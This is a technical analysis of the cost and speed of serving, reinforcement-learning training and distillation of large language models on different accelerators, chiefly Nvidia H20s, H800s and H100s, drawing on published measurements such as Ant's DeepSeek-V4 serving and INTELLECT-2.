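Prefill takes up most of the chip time when users submit long documents and want short answers. Running V4-Pro, Ant's H20s processed up to 1,056 input tokens per second per chip in prefill. In decode, they generated 417 output tokens per second per chip, with eight users per chip each getting about 52. At these rates, a request with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens would take 7.8 chip-seconds of prefill and 2.5 of decode, so 76% of the chip time would go to prefill, the phase the H20 is worse at.

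Across both phases, that is about 900 tokens per second per chip. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 11,200 for the GB300, a newer Blackwell system, with the same request lengths and nearly the same speed per user. If that figure counts input and output tokens across all the chips, the GB300 processes about 12 times as many tokens per second per chip.

The difference in cost is similar. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, estimate that the GB300 costs $0.156 per million output tokens for this kind of request. The same output would cost about $2.20 on H20s at StepFun's $0.80 an hour. The comparison is rough because StepFun's figure is a rental price, while the GB300 estimate is based on the cost of owning the hardware. Shan and colleagues attribute the GB300's lead mainly to its 72-GPU NVLink network, which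 keeps expert traffic off the slower links between servers.

H20s can process very long prompts, but this takes many chips. Four servers with a total of 32 H20s took 5.9 seconds to read 128,000 tokens and 43.7 seconds to read a million. At $0.80 per chip per hour, reading the million-token prompt would cost about $0.31.

### Agents that reread long histories

An agent calls the model again after each action, and every call includes the history so far. Without a stored cache, the server would have to repeat the prefill each time. On Ant's four H20 servers, that would take about 10 seconds per call for a history of 256,000 tokens.

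DeepSeek avoids most of this work by saving V4's compressed cache to disk and loading it when a new request begins with the same text. The compressed cache for a history of 256,000 tokens takes up about 1.3 GB. V4 also keeps uncompressed entries for recent tokens, which would take up about eight times as much space if DeepSeek saved them for the whole history. DeepSeek can instead recompute them from the last 7,808 tokens (128 for each of V4-Pro's 61 layers). Two H20 servers process a prompt of that length in about 0.9 seconds.

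Agents are therefore much easier to serve on weak chips than one would expect from their long inputs, as long as the beginning of the history stays the same and the operator has enough disk space. The software is harder to write, though, because V4's design requires it to keep three kinds of cache and two sets of partly compressed data consistent with one another (LMSYS, 2026).

### Strict latency targets

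An operator can meet tighter latency targets by putting fewer users on each chip. When Ant cut its target for time per output token (TPOT) from 70 to 30 ms, each H20 served a quarter as many users and generated 41% fewer tokens.

Operators can also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. With one user and an 8,000-token prompt, this cut V4-Pro's time per output token on two H20 servers from 26.4 to 5.8 ms. Shan and colleagues note that checking the guesses uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle during decode, so the benefit disappears on an H20 once the batch is large. In Ant's tests with R1, longer drafts raised throughput from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one user per chip, but lowered it from 675 to 554 with 32 users per chip.

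For a single user, the H20 comes close to the newest chips in speed. A server of eight 141 GB H20s generated up to 271 tokens per second with V4-Pro, compared with 384 on the B300. The B300, a Blackwell chip, has about 46 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed and 1.67 times its memory bandwidth. LMSYS credits Ant's optimizations for the H20's speed.

Another reason is that a single user doesn't push either chip near its limits. Eight of these H20s could read V4-Pro's 49 billion active weights in about 1.3 ms, even at one byte per weight, but a step without speculative decoding took 26 ms. Most of that time must go to communication between chips and other delays that the roofline model ignores. Serving this way is also expensive, because one user takes up eight chips. At 271 tokens per second, each H20 produces 34, compared with 760 when it serves 32 users with short contexts.

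### Very large batches

Some work, such as summarizing a large archive overnight, has no latency target, so the operator can make the batch as large as memory allows. The H20 compares worst with an H800 or H100 on this work, because it reaches its arithmetic limit first. In Ant's R1 service, increasing users per chip from 32 to 48 raised throughput by only 6%, even with a looser TPOT target. The A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is similar to the H20's in FP8, so A100s face much the same limit if they have enough memory for the batch.

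### Models too large for one server

V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 800 GB even at four bits each, more than the 768 GB of memory on eight 96 GB H20s. A server with eight 141 GB H20s has 1,128 GB, but it had room for only one user at a context of one million tokens.

Ant solved this by putting half of the layers on each of two servers, which made room for four users at one million tokens or 16 at 256,000. It also slowed the model down, because each token had to pass through both servers. A single user got 150 to 174 tokens per second instead of 183 to 271. Two servers with eight 80 GB A100s each would also have enough memory for the 4-bit weights, but they would have to do the arithmetic in 16-bit or 8-bit integer formats.

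## Reinforcement learning for reasoning models

Reinforcement learning combines rollouts, which resemble serving, with policy updates, which resemble pretraining steps. The chips generating rollouts must keep exchanging data with the chips updating the policy. The right hardware therefore depends on how much time each task takes and whether the two can run on separate clusters.

### The loop

As Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues explain in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the model generates a group of rollouts for each problem, and each rollout gets a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO, a common training method, then compares each rollout with the others for the same problem:

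Advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The policy update makes the tokens in the correct rollouts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even though the chips still had to generate them. After the update, the training chips send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts.

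In synchronous training, every stage waits for the one before:

Time per step = rollouts + scoring + policy update + weight transfer

Rollouts usually take the most time in each training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which rollouts took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of the step. Their own measurements were lower, at 49% for ordinary answers and 58% for longer reasoning. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) found shares from 32% to 71% across eight combinations of model, task and chip. The 32% share came from coding answers that averaged 70 tokens.

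Rollouts take this long even though they need less arithmetic than the training update. Generating a token takes two operations per active weight, while training on it takes six. Many systems also run the finished rollout through the model once or twice more to get token probabilities, which adds two operations per weight each time. In total, the update does three to five times as much arithmetic per token, but it uses the chips far better because it processes whole rollouts at once.

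Yang and colleagues found that the matrix-multiplication units in H100s were active 10% of the time during rollouts and 56% of the time during the policy update. The policy update used only 26% of the chips' memory bandwidth.

These percentages may explain why the H20 suits one stage and not the other. Ten percent of an H100's peak is about 99 TFLOPS, or two-thirds of the H20's peak of 148 TFLOPS. Fifty-six percent is about 554 TFLOPS, or 3.7 times the H20's peak. The comparison is rough because an arithmetic unit can be active without working at its full rate.

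### Synchronous and asynchronous training

In asynchronous training, some chips generate rollouts while others update the model. The generating chips don't wait for the newest weights, so the trainer learns from rollouts that a slightly older version of the model wrote. Engineers call this delay policy lag or staleness:

Lag = version about to be updated − oldest version that wrote any part of the batch

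A lag of one step is enough for both groups of chips to work at the same time. A larger lag also leaves time to send weights over a slow link or finish a long rollout. The lag makes it practical to use separate, dissimilar groups of chips, whereas in ordinary pretraining every step waits for the slowest chip.

Old rollouts can mislead the model because they show what worked for an earlier version. Training methods compensate by using the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the old ones. GRPO removes the incentive to raise or lower that probability beyond a limit, typically about 20%. The limit doesn't apply to large ratios in rollouts with negative advantages. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) found that this gap in the limit caused crashes in larger models, so it capped the ratio at 4.

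Some lag seems harmless. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights at lags of up to four steps, and its rewards rose along the same path as in synchronous training. The model was small and trained on math problems, so the result doesn't establish how much lag a much larger model can tolerate.

Systems limit lag in different ways. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) load new weights mid-rollout, so several versions of the model may generate parts of one answer, and they discard any answer that involved too many versions. Yang and colleagues keep all the rollouts, but the trainer delays releasing new weights if the release would make unfinished rollouts too old.

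When the chips are split into two groups, one group often waits for the other. Yang and colleagues instead ran both stages on every chip at the same time. They kept most of the training data in the server's ordinary memory and moved it onto the GPU a few layers at a time. On H100s, this raised arithmetic unit activity from 10% during rollouts alone to 51%. Four H100s were active 83% of the time when split into two pairs, compared with 96% when each ran both stages.

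The method was 1.10 to 1.30 times as fast as the best split of identical H100s. It also ran on four A800s and on four RTX 4090 gaming cards with 24 GB each. A developer with a few good chips can therefore speed up reinforcement learning without buying a second kind. But rollouts leave an H100's arithmetic units idle, and those are the expensive part of the chip. A developer who can also buy H20s can avoid paying for those idle units.

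### H800s and H20s together

Yan and colleagues tested such a mixture on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights. They compared three clusters that cost about the same to rent: 32 H800s for $169 an hour, 88 H20s for $163, and 24 of each for $171. In the mixed cluster, the H20s generated rollouts and the H800s updated the policy.

At equal budgets, mixed clusters ran 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. These speedups imply that H20s alone took 1.5 times as long as H800s alone on the largest model and 2.1 times as long on the middle one. Reinforcement learning on H20s alone was therefore expensive, though somewhat less so than the 2.3-fold cost estimated earlier for pretraining at the same rents.

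The cost advantages given earlier explain why the mixture did well: 2.72-fold for the H20 in generating and 3.12-fold for the H800 in training. The rents of $1.85 and $5.28 an hour turn these ratios into speeds:

- Generating: H20 speed ÷ H800 speed = 2.72 × 1.85 ÷ 5.28 = 0.95
- Training: H800 speed ÷ H20 speed = 3.12 × 5.28 ÷ 1.85 = 8.9

One H20 generated about as fast as one H800, but one H800 trained about as fast as nine H20s. Errors in the rents wouldn't change these speeds, because Yan and colleagues used the same rents to calculate the costs. At StepFun's prices of $0.80 for the H20 and $2.00 for the H800, the H20 would be 2.4 times cheaper for generating and the H800 would be 3.6 times cheaper for training.

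Generating one token and training on it cost almost the same on either chip, within 6% for all three models, so the all-H20 and all-H800 clusters should have performed about equally. Yan and colleagues attribute the H20s' poor result to the difficulty of training on many chips at once. By the speeds they list, five H20s can do about as much arithmetic per second as one H800, but they couldn't match it in practice.

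Most of the chips in a mixed cluster can be the weaker kind. On the 14-billion-weight model, one H800 could train on tokens about as fast as 3.7 H20s could generate them, so about seven H800s could keep up with 24 H20s. The cluster had 24 of each chip, and the remaining H800s were probably generating rollouts too, which the scheduling software allows.

Another test came close to this proportion. Its mixed cluster of 32 chips cost $86.64 an hour, which at these rents implies 8 H800s and 24 H20s. The cluster ran between 3% slower and 6% faster than 24 H800s, which cost $126.72 an hour. Replacing 16 of the H800s with 24 H20s cut the hourly cost by 32%.

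Yan and colleagues measured speed over 30 training steps but not the quality of the finished models. Gholipour and colleagues found this omission to be common. Of the 80 methods they compared, only 12 had reported gains in both generation speed and how much a model learned from the output.

### Which H800 did they use?

Yan and colleagues list the H800 at 756 TFLOPS and 2 TB/s, which matches the PCIe card rather than the faster module (989 TFLOPS and 3.35 TB/s). If they tested the card, their results would make the H20 look better at generating than it would against the module, and would understate the module's lead over the H20 at training.

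The measured speeds offer a check. The next table predicts generating speed from memory bandwidth and training speed from peak arithmetic.

| Comparison | Prediction for the card | Prediction for the module | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 ÷ H800, generating | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| H800 ÷ H20, training | 5.1 | 6.7 | 8.9 |

Both measurements are closer to what would be expected from the module than from the card. Yan and colleagues may have run the tests on modules and copied the card's specifications, in which case the results need no correction. But the check isn't conclusive, because large batches would also slow generation on the H20, and the problems with training across many chips would slow its updates.

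If the tests used H800 cards, the H800 module could be up to 1.68 times faster than the card at generating and 1.31 times faster at training. At the same rent, the H20's cost advantage in rollouts could fall from 2.72 times to about 1.6 times, and the H800's advantage in training could rise from 3.12 times to about 4.1 times. The H20 would still be cheaper for rollouts and the H800 for training.

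Which chip is cheaper could depend on the model. In StepFun's serving estimates, the H20 was cheaper than the H800 for Qwen3-235B but much more expensive for DeepSeek-V3. A developer training a model like V3 would therefore find the H800 cheaper for both generation and training, and would use H20s only if it couldn't get better chips.

### Chinese accelerators in the rollout pool

In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) added two Chinese chips, Huawei's A910X and Iluvatar CoreX's BI-V150, to a pool of H800s. They list the H800 with the module's specifications. The last two columns show each chip's speed divided by its hourly cost.

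| Chip | Arithmetic speed, TFLOPS | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Cost per hour | TFLOPS per dollar-hour | GB/s per dollar-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BI-V150 | 96 | 32 | 800 | $0.22 | 436 | 3,640 |
| A910X | 313 | 64 | 1,935 | $0.67 | 467 | 2,890 |
| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | $2.00 | 495 | 1,675 |

All three chips provide roughly the same arithmetic performance per dollar, but the BI-V150 provides about twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the H800. The Chinese chips are therefore a reasonable purchase for rollouts but offer no saving on policy updates, even ignoring the difficulty of connecting more of them.

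The best chip for a rollout changes as the rollout grows. At first, each chip works on a large batch of rollouts that are all still short. As some finish, the batch shrinks and the chip has to reread long KV caches for the rest. In tests at a fixed batch size, the BI-V150 was faster than the A910X at short contexts but lost most of that lead at longer ones. The H800 was fastest throughout.

Li and colleagues' software, CadenceRL, therefore moves unfinished rollouts between chips. When a chip is running out of memory, CadenceRL moves its longest rollout off and fills the space with shorter ones, which keeps the chip's batch large. The long rollouts tend to end up on H800s, which run a few of them at a time, so each gets a large share of the bandwidth. The software can transfer a KV cache only between compatible chips in the same cluster, so when a rollout moves to a different kind of chip,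 its text has to go through prefill again.

Compared with the strongest alternative, this raised total generation speed by up to 48% and cut the time for 95% of rollouts to finish by up to 64%. In the mixed-pool tests, which used an 8-billion-weight model, the pool with 16 of each Chinese chip and no H800s generated the most tokens per dollar. Adding H800s made rollouts finish sooner but raised the cost per token.

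Training ran on H800s in every test, with enough of them that the trainer never delayed the rollouts. The results support using Chinese chips for rollouts but provide no evidence about using them for the policy update. Rewards showed no sign that moving rollouts around harmed learning, but the comparison lasted only 30 iterations.

### Rollouts in fewer bits

Storing the weights in fewer bits speeds up small-batch rollouts just as it speeds up serving, even on an A100. Going from BF16 to FP8 also halves the data the trainer sends after each update.

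Reinforcement learning is less tolerant of rounding than serving is. Users need only a good answer, but training also uses the probability the model gave each token. If the trainer's copy of the model gives a token a probability of 50% and the low-precision copy gives it 40%, the ratio is 1.25, which exceeds GRPO's usual limit of 1.2 even though both copies come from the same version of the model.

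Differences in software or chip design can cause the same problem even when the number format stays the same, so a pool of mixed accelerators is especially prone to it. Jaghouar and colleagues generated rollouts in BF16 and still found the probabilities from their serving software too unstable to use, so they recalculated the probabilities on the training cluster. This makes the probabilities used in the update consistent, but the rollouts still come from a slightly different model than the trainer assumes.

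Another remedy is to weight each token by the mismatch and cap the weight so that no token counts too much. *BRORL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes this correction in its training method. The correction makes low-precision rollouts more practical, but a developer still has to check that the model learns as much from them as from higher-precision ones.

### Training over the internet

Prime Intellect, an AI company, trained INTELLECT-2 with rollouts from volunteers' computers around the world. The model has 32 billion weights and started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. Policy updates ran on one trusted cluster. Volunteers could join or leave during the run and use different kinds of GPU.

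Each step used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems. The trainer sent its 62 GB of weights through relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average. In the run with longer answers, a full batch of checked rollouts was ready about 29 minutes later. The cycle took about 43 minutes, or about two training steps of 21 minutes each. Because the trainer used rollouts generated with weights from two steps earlier, the training chips had almost no idle time despite the slow transfer.

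At four bytes per token, 4,096 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each take up about 160 MB, a tiny fraction of the size of the weights.

Because anyone could contribute, the company had to check that volunteers were running the right model. Each computer submitted a compact record of the model's internal values, which a trusted machine could check up to 100 times faster than the volunteer generated the answer. The check can detect a model stored in fewer bits, so volunteers couldn't secretly use low precision to generate answers faster.

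Jaghouar and colleagues say that rollouts used about 4.5 times as much computation as training. That figure probably reflects the capacity of the chips more than the useful arithmetic they did. If it measured useful arithmetic, the volunteers would have had to generate at least 13 tokens for every one the trainer used, because training on a token takes at least three times the operations of generating it. The company did discard problems on which all the rollouts got the same reward, but that would be a very large number of tokens to discard.

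The finished model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B at math (78.8 versus 76.6 on the 2024 AIME competition) and coding (67.8 versus 66.1 on one test), and it got worse at following instructions. The run is good evidence that the loop can work over ordinary internet connections, but weak evidence that a developer could produce a leading model this way.

Later in 2025, the company trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 H200s with a fast network. The model has 106 billion weights, 12 billion of them active, and scored 90.8% on the same math competition. The fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preliminary experiments together took two months. The cluster's combined TPP is 8.1 million, below the 12 million at which the November 2026 rule on remote access applies.

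The rollout servers in that cluster still worked independently. Senghaas and colleagues first used the serving software's standard method for coordinating servers, but total speed soon stopped rising as they added more. When they ran each server separately and had a small program hand out the work, speed rose in proportion to the number of servers. A developer can therefore add slower chips to a rollout pool without fast links to the rest, provided each server can hold the model.

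### Trillion-parameter weights

The largest models have far more weights to send. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up 2 TB. The next table scales up the measured transfer rates and compares them with two faster links running at full speed.

| Link | Time to send 2 TB |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2's relay servers, at 590 Mbit/s | 7.5 hours |
| Yan and colleagues' H800–H20 clusters, at the rate measured for 14 billion weights | 2.2 hours |
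| Li and colleagues' dedicated 20 Gbit/s link between clusters | 13 minutes |
| One 400 Gbit/s network card | 40 seconds |

At 22 minutes per step, a transfer of 7.5 hours would put the rollouts about 20 steps behind, five times the largest lag that Jaghouar and colleagues tested. INTELLECT-2's method would therefore need changes to work with a trillion weights. Yan and colleagues' software instead pauses rollouts and training during the transfer. Even with 14 billion weights, each pause lasted 113 seconds, and transfers took 13.5% of the time on mixed clusters, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone.

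A private link between data centers would be enough to send the weights. Sending 2 TB within a 22-minute step takes about 12 Gbit/s to each site, which can then copy the weights among its own servers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro in BF16 would need 19 Gbit/s, about 1/190 of the 3.7 Tbit/s that two sites would need to pretrain it jointly, exchanging data at every step. Shorter training steps would require a faster link.

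Memory is a harder limit for volunteers. Even a server with eight 96 GB H20s doesn't have enough memory for V4-Pro, and splitting the model across home computers would add an internet delay to every token. A data center full of H20s or A100s could hold many copies of the model.

### Large rollout batches

The H20 loses its advantage when the developer generates many rollouts at once. Liu and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 512 on a model with 1.5 billion weights. They also cut the number of problems per step from 512 to 128, so the number of rollouts per step rose from 8,192 to 65,536. The 64 H100s then generated 72.4 rollouts a second, up from 36.5. Liu and colleagues say this happened because arithmetic replaced memory as the limit, and because the system reused stored prompts more.

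If all the rollouts ran at once, each H100 would go from 128 to 1,024, passing its threshold of about 295. By the earlier batch-size estimate, its output would rise 2.3-fold, close to the measured doubling. An H20's threshold is about 37, so it would already be at its limit with 128 rollouts and gain nothing from more. The H100's lead over the H20 would grow from 2.9-fold to 6.7-fold.

Such large groups can make more of the samples useful for training. The useful share rose from 41% with 16 rollouts per group to 62% with 512, because the rollouts in a larger group were less likely to all succeed or all fail. The model had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, but training with 512 rollouts raised its math score from 61.7 to 63.0 in 174 hours. Continuing with 16 rollouts left the score at 62.0 after 134 hours.

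Memory limits will often keep batches smaller than this. A larger model takes up more of the chip's memory, and long reasoning produces long KV caches, so fewer rollouts fit at once and the chip spends more time reading caches. BRORL's result therefore applies most to small models and short answers. A developer with only H20s could also use smaller groups, but would waste more rollouts.

### Long stragglers

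Some rollouts take much longer than the rest, and in synchronous training all the chips wait for the last one to finish. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests on A800s, a reasoning model's median answer was 8,519 tokens, while 19% of answers reached the 16,384-token limit.

The H20 handles stragglers well because a chip's speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth when it has only one or two rollouts left. For the 14-billion-weight model in the earlier example, generating 16,384 tokens would take at least 115 seconds on an H20, 137 on an H100 and 224 on an A100. Stragglers are a problem for chips with slow memory, such as the BI-V150, which would need almost ten minutes.

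Asynchronous training lets the other chips keep working while a slow response finishes, but by then the model may have changed too much for the response to be used. Slow chips make this more likely, so some of the tokens they generate are discarded, which makes the usable ones more expensive than they first appear.

Long rollouts also strain the memory of the chips that update the policy. Senghaas and colleagues could train on sequences of up to 48,000 tokens with the model spread over 32 H200s, which have 141 GB of memory each, but some tasks needed at least 64,000. Moving intermediate results to the servers' ordinary memory raised the limit to 72,000 tokens and slowed training only slightly, so limited GPU memory does not necessarily rule out training on long reasoning.

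### Agents waiting for tools

When a model learns to work as an agent, it stops after each action and waits for the result. INTELLECT-3's coding tasks used more than 4,000 sandboxes at once to run the model's code safely. These sandboxes are small, isolated environments that run on ordinary processors. At a target of 256 per server, they need about 16 servers.

The software that manages the sandboxes can cause more delay than the processors do. With a standard setup, each command took up to 2.5 seconds even when the code ran in milliseconds. A software-engineering task allowed up to 200 turns, so an agent could have spent more than eight minutes waiting. Senghaas and colleagues wrote a system that sends commands directly to the sandboxes, and they started new sandboxes in under ten seconds.

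Faster accelerators can't shorten this wait, so it narrows the performance gap between fast and slow chips. An idle H20 also wastes less money than an idle H800. Operators can fill the time with other rollouts, but the paused rollouts still occupy memory unless the software moves their caches elsewhere. The H20's 96 GB is therefore an advantage over the H800's 80 GB.

The H20's advantage shrinks when tools return a lot of text, because the model must process each web page or error log in a prefill phase, which is slowed by the chip's slow arithmetic. H20s are therefore a good match for agents that run many short commands. An agent that reads long documents after every action is closer to long-input serving, which H20s do badly.

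## Distillation and synthetic data

A developer can also give a model reasoning ability by training it on the output of a model that already reasons well, rather than by running reinforcement learning on it. The three ways to do this have different chip requirements.

In answer distillation, the teacher writes answers and the developer fine-tunes the student on them. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes these probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher grades each token.

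| Method | Work that resembles serving | Work that resembles pretraining | Both models in memory at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer distillation | teacher writes answers (decode) | student trains on the text | no |
| Logit distillation | teacher reads text (prefill) | student trains on the teacher's probabilities | only if the developer doesn't store the teacher's output first |
| On-policy distillation | student writes (decode), teacher reads (prefill) | student trains on graded answers | every step uses both, but they can run on separate chips or take turns |

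### Training on a teacher's answers

DeepSeek collected 804,745 answers with an average length of 5,355 tokens, most of them from an early version of R1, and fine-tuned six smaller models on them, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of the students was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights. With 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens and two passes through the data, the six-operations formula gives:

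6 × 32 billion × 800,000 × 5,000 × 2 ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ operations

That is about 1/6,300 of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. DeepSeek made two to three passes over the data, and a third pass would add 50% to the compute. At 16 bytes per weight, the student needs 512 GB of memory during training, so it fits on one eight-chip server of any type in this table. The times assume 40% MFU in BF16.

| Chip | Memory of eight chips, GB | Days to train the student |
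|---|---|---|
| A100 | 640 | 18 |
| H100 or H800 module | 640 | 5.6 |
| H20 | 768 | 38 |

Ten H20 servers would finish the job in under four days. With DeepSeek's batch of 64 answers, each training step would take about 13 seconds, and exchanging gradients over 50 GB/s links would add only about 0.3 seconds. At StepFun's rental prices, the job would cost about $5,800 on H20s and $2,200 on H800s. The H20 is as poor a choice here as in pretraining, but the cost is too low to be an obstacle.

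Generating the answers can take more chip time than training on them. DeepSeek spent 5,000 H800-hours creating its dataset, compared with about 1,080 for training the 32-billion-weight student at 40% MFU. Generation took longer even though writing 4 billion tokens with R1, which uses 37 billion weights per token, takes only a fifth as many operations as training the student. This is because decoding leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. DeepSeek had to create the dataset only once for all six students.

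Sixteen H20s could generate 4 billion tokens of teacher output in about four days at the 714 tokens per second per chip that Ant reached when serving R1. Generating answers that are later discarded would add to that time. The finished text takes up about 16 GB, so an ordinary internet connection is enough to send it from a teacher model in one country to a student model in another.

In a smaller project on A100s, training used more chip time than generation. *D-CORE* (2026) had Qwen3-8B generate 40,000 training samples for itself, which took 25 hours on one A100. Fine-tuning then took 11 hours, but on eight A100s, for a total of 88 chip-hours. For the 14-billion-weight version, generation took 30 chip-hours and fine-tuning took 168.

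### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In logit distillation, the teacher processes existing text in a single forward pass, as in prefill. Arithmetic speed limits both this pass and the student's training, so the H20's memory bandwidth helps little with either.

The simplest setup keeps both models in memory and runs the teacher at every step. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) compared this with running the teacher once and storing its 100 highest probabilities for each token. The teacher had 8 billion weights and the student about 3.2 billion. On one H200, storing the output cut peak memory from 103 to 78 GB and the time per step from 25.9 to 18.5 seconds, with almost the same training loss. Computing the loss in small pieces reduced the peak further, to 58 GB. The job was originally too big for an H20 or an 80 GB A100, but would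 then fit on either.

The drawback is storage. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, give the storage needed per token with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The last column gives the total for the 4 billion tokens in the earlier example.

| What the developer stores | Bytes per token | Total for 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | 303,872 | 1,200 TB |
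| Final hidden state | 8,192 | 33 TB |
| 256 highest probabilities | 1,536 | 6 TB |
| Text only | 4 | 0.016 TB |

The final hidden state is the list of numbers that the model's last matrix converts into logits. If the developer stores it, they can reconstruct all the logits with one matrix multiplication per token, but they also need the teacher's last matrix. A developer who can access the teacher only through a service that returns text is limited to answer distillation.

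Storing only the highest probabilities loses information. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the usual version of this method does not constrain the total probability the student gives to the omitted tokens. Recovering Qwen3-8B's full distribution would take 4,097 probabilities per token, three times as much data as the hidden state. In their experiments, however, the choice of teacher and student mattered more than the lost information. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, instead stored a random sample of the teacher's probabilities, drawn so that it matches the full distribution on average. Training students of 300 million to 3 billion weights on these samples added less than 10% overhead compared with ordinary training.

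### Grading the student's own tokens

On-policy distillation uses the same loop as reinforcement learning, with the teacher in place of the scorer. The student generates an answer, the teacher reads it in one forward pass, and each token gets a grade:

Grade = log(teacher's probability for the token) − log(student's probability for the token)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 25%, the grade is +0.69, and the update makes the student more likely to produce that token. The student's own work is split between chips in the same way as in reinforcement learning.

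The teacher's grading pass can take a large share of the arithmetic but little time. With an 8-billion-weight student and a 32-billion-weight teacher, the student uses 64 billion operations to generate a token and train on it, and the teacher uses another 64 billion to grade it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives nearly equal totals for a similar run, at 8.2 × 10¹⁹ operations for the student and 8.4 × 10¹⁹ for the teacher, but notes that such counts overstate the practical burden of grading. In the AllSpark Team's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), where the student had 4 billion weights and the teacher came from the same base model, the teacher's server averaged only 9.8% utilization. Chips with a fifth of the speed would still have been idle about half the time. A teacher eight times as large would have filled most of the idle time on the original chips.

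The teacher doesn't have to share chips with the student. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a post-training system that supports a teacher on a separate server, as long as it uses the same tokens as the student. *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL* (Patiño, Rasul and colleagues, 2026) needed a separate server because its 235-billion-weight teacher took up more than 400 GB. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) instead keeps several teachers in ordinary memory and loads them one at a time onto the training chips.

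The student needs a faster link to the teacher when it uses more of the teacher's output. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version of on-policy distillation compares the two models only on the token the student chose, so the teacher returns one number per token. Comparing them on the full vocabulary would take about 150 million numbers for a 1,000-token answer, or 300 MB at two bytes each. Patiño and colleagues sent only the highest probabilities, but the transfer still became the bottleneck until they switched to a more compact encoding.

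A smaller teacher may also be enough. Patiño and colleagues found that a 4-billion-weight student reached nearly the same math score with a 30-billion-weight teacher as with the 235-billion-weight one, although the larger teacher itself scored almost 10 points higher than the smaller one. The smaller teacher uses 3 billion weights per token instead of 22 billion, so its grading takes about a seventh as much arithmetic.

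On-policy distillation seems better suited than reinforcement learning to generating rollouts on different chips from those used for training, or in fewer bits. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the probabilities from the copy of a model that generates rollouts drifted from those of the copy being trained. Distillation of a 7-billion-weight student still worked at over 200 times the mismatch of standard serving software and failed at about twice that level. Two reinforcement learning methods failed at about 12 and 60 times the standard mismatch.

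They attribute the difference to how answers are graded. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer earns a reward no matter how good the model already is, so answers from a slightly different model can keep pushing the weights in the wrong direction. In distillation, the grades fall to zero once the student matches the teacher, regardless of which model wrote the answers.

This tolerance saves time, because generation and grading took 76% of each step in the standard setup. Training with FP8 rollouts from slightly outdated weights reached the same quality 1.62 times sooner, but using FP8 in every layer ruined the 7-billion-weight student. All the chips were Nvidia GH200s, so the case for mixing chip types is an inference from the measured tolerance. Older chips can run the whole loop for small models. *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion weights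 on eight A100s, and speed was highest with four chips generating and four training.

### How DeepSeek-V4 merged its specialists

DeepSeek used on-policy distillation at a much larger scale for V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained separate specialist models in areas such as math, coding and agent tasks, each with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. More than ten of these specialists then served as teachers, grading the outputs of a single student model that learned to combine their abilities. Distillation replaced the reinforcement learning stage in which DeepSeek had trained its previous model on all the areas at once.

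The specialists' training runs don't depend on one another, so a developer could put them on separate clusters with no fast link between them. But each cluster would still need enough memory to train a full-size model, about 19 TB for V4-Pro.

DeepSeek compared probabilities over the full vocabulary because grading only the chosen token gave noisy updates and often made training unstable. With this many large teachers, the weights and logits would have overwhelmed the chips' memory, so DeepSeek kept most of the data elsewhere:

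- Ten teachers of V4-Pro's size would take up about 8 TB at four bits per weight, as much as the memory of 100 H100s. DeepSeek kept the weights in central storage and loaded each teacher, split across many chips, when it was needed.
- For each token, it saved only the teacher's final hidden state. With V4-Pro's dimensions, that is about 14 kB in BF16, compared with 256 kB for all the logits. For a million-token answer, the totals are 14 GB and 256 GB.
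- The matrix that turns hidden states into logits takes up about 1.8 GB per teacher. DeepSeek sorted the training examples by teacher so that a chip never had to hold more than one of these matrices.

Reconstructing the logits adds about 1.8 billion operations per token, or 2% of a forward pass. Even on an H20, that is little extra computation for moving one-eighteenth as much data. DeepSeek also loaded weights and hidden states while the chips were computing.

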